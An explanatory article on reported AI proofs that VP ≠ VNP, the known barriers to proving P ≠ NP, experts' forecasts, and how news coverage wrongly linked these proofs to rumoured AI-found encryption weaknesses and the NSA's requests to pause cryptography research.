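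The reason is that such a property would also be a test for randomness. Listing a Boolean circuit's answers to every n-bit input gives a table with 2^n entries. If a property holds for most random tables but never for the table of a small circuit, anyone who can check it quickly can tell the tables of small circuits from random ones. But cryptographers believe that some small circuits produce tables that no quick test can distinguish from random ones. If they are right, no property of this kind can be checked quickly.

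Aaronson writes that diagonalization "should" let the new proofs avoid this barrier. He doesn't elaborate, but the usual explanation is that diagonalization doesn't need a test for randomness. It constructs a task that differs from every program on a list, and this doesn't provide a quick test for other tables.

Only one of the two cases in Anthropic's proof uses diagonalization, though. The other uses a rank argument, and rank arguments are usually natural. Presumably this one works only because of an assumption in its case. It was also never clear how strong the natural proofs barrier was for arithmetic circuits. An arithmetic version would need small circuits whose polynomials look random to every quick test, and there is less evidence that these exist than that their Boolean equivalents do.

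### The relativization barrier

Diagonalization faces another barrier, which is older and doesn't depend on any assumption. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered what would happen if every program could consult an "oracle", a subroutine that answers one type of question in a single step. They showed that the answer to P vs NP depends on the oracle:

- **An oracle for memory-limited problems:** This oracle answers any question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Such a computer can try all the candidate solutions to an NP problem one after another, reusing the same memory. With this oracle, P equals NP.
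- **An oracle for passwords:** This oracle has a secret list with at most one password of each length, and confirms whether a given string is on it. Whether there is a 100-bit password is easy to check if someone proposes one, but a program that has to find it may need to try 2^100 strings, or about 10^30. With this oracle, P doesn't equal NP.

Diagonalization generally works the same way with or without an oracle. To carry out the new task, a computer runs each program on the list and reverses its answer, and if the program consults the oracle, the computer consults it too. A proof of P ≠ NP that used only diagonalization would therefore also work with the oracle for memory-limited problems. But P equals NP with that oracle, so no such proof can exist. Any proof of P ≠ NP needs a step that fails with some oracles.

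An oracle for arithmetic circuits would presumably be an extra gate that computes a fixed family of polynomials in one operation. If adding some such gate to both VP and VNP made them equal, a proof that worked unchanged with every gate couldn't separate the original classes. Aaronson thinks there is "probably" an explanation of how the new proofs avoid an arithmetic version of the barrier, but says he can't give it yet. The first commenter under his post asks whether such a version exists.

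This gap matters for P vs NP. Complexity theorists would probably most like to reuse the part of the proofs that gets the diagonalization past the barrier, if there is one. If that part depends on how polynomials behave, it may not work for Boolean circuits, which only have to give the right values on 0s and 1s.

Avoiding the barriers may not be enough, either. In 2010, Ryan Williams combined diagonalization with a slightly faster algorithm to prove a lower bound for a restricted kind of Boolean circuit. His proof avoids both barriers and a newer one, algebrization, which Aaronson and Avi Wigderson described in 2008. But the problem he proved hard for these circuits comes from a class far larger than NP, and sixteen years later P vs NP is still open.

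### Geometric Complexity Theory

Mulmuley and Sohoni introduced Geometric Complexity Theory in 2001 as a plan for resolving P vs NP, starting with the permanent and determinant.

Their approach relies on the symmetries of the permanent and the determinant. Swapping two rows of a matrix leaves the permanent unchanged but reverses the determinant's sign. Adding one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged but generally changes the permanent. Among polynomials of degree n in the entries of an n×n matrix, each of the two is determined by its full set of symmetries, up to a constant factor.

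Mulmuley and Sohoni considered every polynomial that one can make or approximate by replacing the entries of a large determinant with combinations of other variables. If the permanent is one of them, its symmetries have to be compatible with the determinant's. Representation theory, the algebra of symmetry, makes this condition precise. A mismatch would prove that the determinant is too small to produce the permanent. The plan is attractive because finding one mismatch for each size could replace ruling out every possible circuit.

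In 2016, Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova showed that the simplest type of mismatch can't prove a superpolynomial bound, but they did not rule out more complicated types. Fortnow wrote in 2009 that Mulmuley expected the program to take about 100 years, if it worked at all.

Before November, the best lower bound over the complex numbers came from Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre, who showed in 2004 that a determinant needs at least n²/2 rows to produce the permanent of an n×n matrix. The best known construction uses 2^n − 1 rows. For a 3×3 matrix that is 7, which mathematicians have proved is the minimum. The new theorem replaces n²/2 with a bound that grows faster than any polynomial, and the bound also holds for determinants that only approximate the permanent.

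The November proofs reached the first goal of Mulmuley and Sohoni's program, but they didn't test its methods. Aaronson calls their route "more direct", and Fortnow writes that Anthropic's proof uses "essentially no algebraic geometry". If the program's methods had produced the result, that would have been a good sign for its later stages, which deal with P and NP. Those stages look about as hard as before. The theorem doesn't refute the program, though. It shows that no determinant of polynomial size can produce or approximate the permanent, but not whether a mismatch in the symmetries could be used to prove this. Fortnow writes that he can't say what the proof means for the program's future.

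### Could the methods work on P vs NP?

The British magazine New Scientist asked three researchers about the proofs, and 张 reports their comments in Chinese. Tom Gur, at the University of Cambridge, said the advance goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques. He considers the results a powerful tool for studying how hard computational problems are, but said researchers still need to find out how widely the results apply. Varun Kanade, at the University of Oxford, said that solving P vs NP still requires new mathematical methods. Ben Livshits, a computer security researcher at Imperial College London, said that AI can now do research-level work in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that the long-term effects on science deserve careful thought.

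Gur's comparison with earlier techniques seems right. In 2021, Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved a superpolynomial lower bound for arithmetic circuits, a breakthrough at the time. But their bound was for circuits of very small fixed depth, such as 10, while a general VP circuit's depth may have to grow with n. The November bounds apply to circuits of any depth.

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove That Certain Problems Are Truly Hard*, an article about the 2021 result, helps explain both Gur's optimism and his caution. It describes arithmetic problems as mirroring computation more broadly. For example, one can count the routes that visit every point in a network exactly once using only addition and multiplication, but this seems to take exponentially longer as the network grows. P vs NP also allows all other operations, such as comparing two values, and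 the article says that allowing more operations complicates things.

Two Chinese reports were more hopeful than these researchers. 张 opens with the hope that the results will bring new ideas for solving P vs NP, and 杨 writes that the mathematical methods can inspire such ideas. Neither names a method or an idea, and 张 doesn't attribute the hope to any researcher. The hope isn't unreasonable, but Kanade's comment summarizes the situation better.

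At least one project uses the permanent to separate other complexity classes. samueleverett01's *bss-permanent-separations*, which is mostly AI-written and includes Lean proofs, presents several such results for Blum, Shub and Smale's machines, which calculate with exact real numbers. One of them separates the real-number version of NP from a more powerful class, the problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. It isn't clear whether the project uses the November bounds. Either way, this result is different from P ≠ NP, which would separate NP from P for machines that work with bits.

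Simpler versions of the two proofs would make it easier to see which steps depend on polynomials and which might also work for Boolean circuits. Mathematicians have quickly simplified at least one other AI proof. In early October, OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception to the expected behavior of prime numbers, don't exist. Within weeks, mathematicians posted a series of simpler versions, many of them made with the help of AI models, according to the November 5 edition of Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. One, by the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, is three pages long.

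### From 97% to 95% to 96%

VP ≠ VNP can also count as evidence that P ≠ NP, even if it doesn't help anyone prove it. One reason is that, by Bürgisser's theorem, VP ≠ VNP follows if some NP problem needs large Boolean circuits (over some fields, the theorem assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis). Most experts believe that some NP problem does need them, so the proofs of VP ≠ VNP confirm a consequence of that belief.

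But most experts already expected VP ≠ VNP, so the news couldn't change their minds much. Aaronson's estimates show roughly how much it changed his:

| When | Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP | Odds in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 26 | 97% | about 32 to 1 |
| After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 95% | 19 to 1 |
| After the proofs of VP ≠ VNP | 96% | 24 to 1 |

The increase from 19 to 24 is a factor of about 1.26, so by Bayes's rule, Aaronson treated the news as about 1.26 times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP. For example, this fits someone who would have given VP ≠ VNP a 99% chance if P ≠ NP and a 78% chance if P = NP. The factor is rough because Aaronson gave whole percentages in reply to a friend's question.

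The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had a larger effect, dividing the odds by about 1.7. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, a Gizmodo article, explains the hypothesis in plain terms. People are fairly sure that no computer can solve a problem called 3-SAT in polynomial time, and the hypothesis gave them an idea of how much longer than that it takes. (Pearl cheerfully admits to paraphrasing a YouTube video, "probably badly".)

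The 3-SAT problem is to find values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, every method takes at least about 2^(cn) steps for some positive constant c. The refutation means that, however small c is, some method is faster than that, but it need not run in polynomial time. A hypothetical method that took 2^√n steps would also contradict the hypothesis. With a million variables, 2^√n has 302 digits, compared with 3,011 for 2^(n/100) and 19 for n³.

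P ≠ NP is therefore compatible with the refutation, but 3-SAT turned out to be easier than most experts had thought, which makes an even faster method a little more plausible. 3-SAT is also as hard as any problem in NP, so the refutation is directly about the problems in P vs NP, while VP ≠ VNP is about a different type of computation. It makes sense that the refutation affected Aaronson's estimate more.

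### How soon might a proof come?

On November 25, the day after he gave the figure of 96%, Aaronson wrote that he felt in his bones, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". VP ≠ VNP and the results around it barely changed his confidence that P ≠ NP is true, but they made him expect a proof much sooner.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner on November 19 whether AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. He replied that one could no longer be sure of such things, and the next morning he woke up to the news of the proof.

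In the post of November 25, Aaronson puts most weight on new lower bounds. OpenAI had just proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^(9/4) operations. For n = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, that is a billion operations, compared with a trillion for the method taught in school and 100 million just to read the entries. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, so the new part was the proof that no method can do better. Aaronson had never expected it to be much easier to prove that the exponent is above 2 than to prove P ≠ NP.

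OpenAI had also determined the minimum number of operations for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Since the 1960s the standard method had taken about N log N operations for N numbers. The minimum is about N times the square root of log N, again with a matching lower bound. The table compares the three lower bounds.

| Task | Lower bound | Faster than every polynomial? | Operations allowed |
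|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent of an n×n matrix | 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) | Yes | Addition and multiplication |
| Product of two n×n matrices | About n^(9/4) | No | Addition and multiplication |
| Fourier transform of N numbers | About N × (log N)^(1/2) | No | Adding multiples of numbers |

None of these bounds applies to Boolean circuits. They are strong evidence that AI has become very good at proving arithmetic lower bounds, and Aaronson's forecast extends that trend to P vs NP. The trend could continue, since people had also considered the arithmetic bounds far out of reach. But Aaronson doesn't describe a method for getting from arithmetic circuits to Boolean ones, and he had written the day before that nobody knew whether a proof would come tomorrow or in a year. The trend is also hard to judge from successes alone, and nobody outside the companies knows how often their models have failed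 to prove P ≠ NP.

More people are now trying to prove P ≠ NP. In a comment on Aaronson's November 24 post, the mathematician Pace Nielsen mentions a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof.

Fortnow's forecast is the opposite of Aaronson's. On November 24 he wrote that P vs NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine", and on December 3 he devoted a post on Computational Complexity to the problem. He believes that P ≠ NP and that he won't see a proof in his lifetime, and he would be happy to be wrong about either. He advises against expecting AI to settle the question soon.

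Fortnow's main reason is that nobody has a good approach. A proof of P ≠ NP has to show that every fast algorithm fails, and he thinks we don't understand computation well enough for that. He gives the example of neural networks, whose power nobody can really explain. A proof would have to show that no choice of weights lets an efficient network find large groups of mutual friends, and then do the same for every other type of fast algorithm. He says using language models on P vs NP is "like getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon".

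A reader named Patrick objected in the comments that if AI can soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months, then Fortnow has to be confident that humans wouldn't have solved P vs NP in hundreds of years. Patrick compared P vs NP to the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Someone a few centuries ago could have said that nobody would ever rule out every denser arrangement, but mathematicians eventually did, using techniques that didn't exist when Kepler made the conjecture. Patrick thought it would be more reasonable to be confident only about today's AI models.

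Patrick is right that a proof isn't hopeless just because it has to rule out infinitely many possibilities, since proving VP ≠ VNP also required ruling out infinitely many circuits. Fortnow's point about the lack of approaches is stronger, because the arithmetic methods don't seem to cover everything a computer can do. But a lack of approaches is weak evidence about timing. The best lower bound for general arithmetic circuits had stood for 43 years, which would have suggested that VP ≠ VNP would take much longer too. A lifetime is also a long time for a forecast about AI. Fortnow's view seems more convincing for the next year than for the next few decades.

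Fortnow also points out that a solution might make little practical difference. P could equal NP, but with an algorithm too slow to use, or P ≠ NP could be true while existing software works well on the problems people care about.

### "Warm-up", "outer wall" and "cousin"

Aaronson wrote on November 24 that people had considered VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" to proving P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst 2026), a newsletter article that opens with Aaronson's post, uses almost the same words. This is historically correct, since Valiant himself suggested that an algebraic approach might make it easier to tell the permanent and determinant apart. But a warmup normally comes right before the main event, so readers could easily assume that P vs NP is next. The word also doesn't convey that the problem took 47 years to solve.

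新智元's image of a fortress whose outer wall has fallen while the inner door remains shut is better in this respect, because it makes clear that P vs NP is still open. It also fits Bürgisser's theorem quite well, since a proof that some NP problem needs large Boolean circuits would also have proved VP ≠ VNP (given the hypothesis about zeros where necessary). But it doesn't fit P ≠ NP itself, because someone could in principle have proved P ≠ NP and left VP vs VNP open, which would mean opening the inner door without breaching the outer wall. The image also suggests that the methods used to prove VP ≠ VNP will help with P vs NP, and nobody knows whether they will.

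"Cousin" would be the safest of the three words, because it implies that the problems are related but not that solving one brings us closer to solving the other. It is also the least informative, so a reporter who used it would still have to explain that VP vs VNP is about addition and multiplication, while P vs NP is about everything a computer can do.

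## How did a proof that something is hard end up in stories about broken encryption?

VP ≠ VNP means that a task is hard, and encryption relies on tasks being hard, so the new theorem doesn't threaten it. The proofs appeared in stories about encryption because they came out in the same week as rumors that AI companies were hiding discoveries about how to break it. The companies had in fact found weaknesses in some encryption, but neither they nor the US government has publicly connected these to VP ≠ VNP. Reporters connected the two subjects through P vs NP, which resembles VP vs VNP. If P equaled NP, that would be bad for encryption.

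### "P=NP" in a page title

On November 28, the American news site Axios covered the proofs, the rumors and P vs NP in one article, Basu and Sabin's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). The page title, which appears in browser tabs and often in search results, is "P=NP: Rumors swirl that AI models have cracked dangerous math secrets". This title suggests there were rumors that AI had proved P = NP, but the article reports no such rumors. The summary for search engines and social media warns that everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk if AI solves P vs NP. A proof that P ≠ NP would also solve the problem, but it would put nothing at risk.

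The article opens with the prospect of AI proving P = NP and the danger this would pose to global security. It then says that OpenAI and Anthropic recently published proofs "addressing a mathematical cousin of P vs. NP". "Cousin" is fair, but "addressing" leaves unclear what they proved. After that opening, readers could easily assume that AI had proved a cousin of P = NP and was getting close to the dangerous answer, when it had proved a cousin of P ≠ NP. The article then moves on to what the companies might be hiding.

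The second half is more careful. Under the label "reality check", Basu and Sabin explain that a proof of P = NP wouldn't necessarily provide a method fast enough to use. They quote Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, who says that almost all cryptography would become "theoretically breakable" but not necessarily broken in practice. They note that no AI has been publicly shown to break any widely used modern encryption, and that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. They also correctly point out that even if P ≠ NP, AI could find shortcuts for the specific problems behind today's encryption.

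The article ends with Aaronson's feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. This is an odd choice for an article about threats to encryption, because such a proof wouldn't break any encryption.

### What P = NP would mean for encryption

In public-key encryption, anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the recipient has the private key that unlocks it. The two keys are mathematically related, so a computer can quickly check whether a proposed private key fits the public key. Finding the private key is therefore an NP problem, and if P = NP, there is a polynomial-time method for finding it.

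Mouha says "almost all" cryptography because a few systems would remain secure. One is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random secret key that is as long as the message and never used again. For any message of the same length, some key would produce the same encrypted text, so even unlimited computing power can't reveal which message was sent.

Whether the other systems would fail in practice depends on how fast the method is. A method that took n^100 steps for a key of n bits would be polynomial, but for a 256-bit key it would need a 241-digit number of steps. That is far slower than trying every possible key, which takes at most 2^256 tries, a 78-digit number. A method that took n^3 steps would need about 17 million for the same key, which a laptop can do in under a second.

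VP ≠ VNP doesn't provide a method for computing anything. The opposite result, VP = VNP, would have been more worrying for cryptographers, because by Bürgisser's theorem it would have implied that small circuits can find private keys (assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis where necessary). The November proofs ruled that out, so they are, if anything, slightly good news for encryption.

They don't make it secure, though, since a codebreaker's computer isn't limited to addition and multiplication.

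### What P ≠ NP would mean for encryption

A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't break any encryption system, nor would it prove that any of them is secure. Encryption needs problems that are hard on typical instances, while P ≠ NP only means that no fast program solves *every* instance of certain problems. A fast program might still solve all but one in a million. Encryption software picks its keys at random, so if such a program existed for finding private keys, only about one user in a million would be safe.

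It also needs a way of creating hard instances together with their solutions, since the recipient has to have the private key. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, depending on how much of this is true:

| World | Problems in NP | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy (P = NP, or nearly) | Almost none is secure |
| Heuristica | Hard in some cases, but easy in typical ones | Almost none is secure |
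| Pessiland | Hard in typical cases, but nobody can create hard instances with known solutions | Almost none is secure |
| Minicrypt | Hard instances with known solutions exist | Secure for people who already share a secret key |
| Cryptomania | Some also allow public keys | Public-key encryption is secure too |

Proving P ≠ NP would rule out at most the first of these worlds, and VP ≠ VNP isn't known to rule out any. Most cryptographers assume we live in Cryptomania.

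Even there, a particular system can fail. Some widely used public-key encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring, or finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. It's easy to multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, but harder to find 83 and 97 from 8,051. For numbers with hundreds of digits, no known method is fast enough on an ordinary computer. But nobody has shown that factoring is as hard as every other problem in NP, and most experts think it isn't. Someone could therefore discover a fast way to factor without proving anything about P vs NP.

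No theorem guarantees that these systems are secure. People trust them because attempts to break them have failed. A commentator quoted on skybrian-links.exe.xyz, a blog of links, argues that this is a great time for AI to become good at attacking encryption, because the hard problems that withstand the attacks will deserve more confidence. The commentator allows for two exceptions: AI might undermine all the hard problems, or we might live in Minicrypt, a hypothetical world where public-key encryption is impossible.

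### Bombshells and a joint statement

Much of the coverage of the rumors goes back to Aaronson's post of November 25. He wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the labs were withholding one or more startling results in cryptography. But he was "much, much less confident" about what the results were, and feared that people had garbled the details in passing them on. Basu and Sabin quote the first statement and leave out his doubts.

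Aaronson also distinguished lower bounds, such as VP ≠ VNP, from new algorithms. He wrote that along with so many lower bounds there would be surprising algorithms, some of which would break encryption now in use.

The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy had less evidence. He told BBC Radio 4 that nobody was talking about the problem at the heart of protecting our electronic secrets, and that some people wondered whether the companies had solved it and kept quiet, according to The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026). This is speculation based on the companies' silence, and they would probably have been just as quiet if they had tried to solve the problem and failed.

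The same article also quotes a doubter, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who thought it unlikely that any discoveries would undo encryption by the end of the week. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (John D. Cook, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that the labs had no such breakthroughs.

On December 2, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), confirmed that the rumors had some basis. They said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, though a threat can be significant without being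 immediate.

The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency had made the request weeks earlier, before the rumors appeared online.

The two companies responded on December 5 with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say that the weaknesses:

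- lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed
- aren't an immediate threat to the public
- don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers
- have nothing to do with Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography

The joint statement doesn't name the affected systems or announce a pause. But on December 6 Reuters reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. An Axios article from the same day, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), was less definite about whether all three had paused. In the text that interstice (2026) copied to LessWrong, VandeHei writes that the companies haven't cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

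### Did the weaknesses have anything to do with VP ≠ VNP?

The joint statement mentions neither VP ≠ VNP nor P vs NP, and none of these reports traces the weaknesses to the proofs. The Financial Times, as relayed by Faisal, attributed the NSA's warning to private, unpublished breakthroughs, and the Washington Post also described an AI discovery that wasn't public, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI. The VP ≠ VNP papers fit that description poorly, since they had been public for nine days by the time of the warning.

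The dates also suggest that the encryption concerns didn't come from the proof. VandeHei writes that the companies and the government had been discussing the issue since the summer. Anthropic had put its cryptography work on hold in October, according to the Reuters report, while OpenAI dates its proof of VP ≠ VNP to November 6. The companies aren't publishing their methods, so outsiders can't rule out that some technique was useful for both the proof and the cryptography work, but there is no evidence of one.

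A looser connection is that the same companies' models produced both, and a model that can settle a 47-year-old problem might also find something cryptographers have missed. The Guardian made this argument on November 28, as summarized in *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. It describes most of the recent mathematical results as abstract, but says experts see them as a sign that AI can solve problems they had expected to remain unsolved. This is a good reason to take the rumors seriously, but it would apply equally if the theorem had been about geometry.

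### How the two stories merged

People were worrying about encryption before either proof appeared. In mid-October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that OpenAI's release of more than 300 mathematical results had alarmed some leading cryptographers. The worries included P vs NP by November 23, when Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) described a panic on social media. One user wrote that P = NP was next after the Riemann hypothesis, and another that bitcoin would be worth nothing if P = NP. The article appeared more than three hours before Anthropic uploaded its proof of VP ≠ VNP.

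Raw Story also had a better reason to bring up P = NP. After AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams said computer scientists should give P = NP a little more weight. That result does provide faster algorithms, which could matter for encryption. Williams asked OpenAI whether the result made any encryption systems insecure, and the company was "reasonably confident" that it didn't.

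The press then added the proofs of VP ≠ VNP to its existing coverage of broken encryption, although a proof that something is hard suggests the opposite. This didn't happen immediately, since none of the headlines collected above from November 24 to 26 mentions encryption.

The change is easiest to see in two articles that the same reporter wrote for The News International on November 28. The first, published at 12:01 in Pakistan, covers the encryption rumors without mentioning P vs NP or VP vs VNP. It includes Aaronson's doubts and Woodward's comment. The second, published at 17:42, mixes up the two problems. It repeats the quotations from du Sautoy and Aaronson under the heading "World's encryption at stake", but leaves out Aaronson's doubts and Woodward's comment. Du Sautoy had spoken only of "the problem" that protects our secrets, but in an article about P vs NP, readers will assume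 he meant P vs NP.

Axios published its article 52 minutes after the second of these. The next day, the Lebanese site Ya Libnan reposted it as *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026).

Other outlets soon shortened the story to "math breakthroughs threaten encryption". Iowa Public Radio's *Could AI break encryption?* (2026), a page for a national radio segment, says that AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics worry cybersecurity experts. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (2026), an AFP story, and *Alors qu'OpenAI et Anthropic annoncent de plus en plus de percées mathématiques*, on a French site for programmers, have much the same message in their headlines. The breakthroughs did raise such fears, but readers could easily conclude that the theorems themselves weaken encryption. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* avoids this by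 explaining that most famous open problems have little effect on daily life, with the security of public-key encryption an exception.

By December 4, the connection had been illustrated. Parekh (2026) opened an issue of the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* with an animated staircase of AI proofs, from Navier–Stokes to VP vs VNP, climbing toward a shaking padlock. The staircase works as an image of AI getting better at mathematics, but it gets the meaning of the theorems backwards, because VP ≠ VNP is a step away from broken encryption, if it bears on encryption at all.

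Graham Lovelace dropped the distinction completely in a Substack note from early December, writing that in the rush to solve famous mathematical challenges, the AI companies "cracked complex formulae underpinning the basis of cryptography", and have now made further discoveries that could undermine encryption. Neither VP ≠ VNP nor the Riemann hypothesis is such a formula. The companies' joint statement says they test their models' cryptographic abilities on purpose, to learn what a model can do before releasing it and to give defenders time to act, so by their account the weaknesses weren't a side effect of chasing famous theorems.
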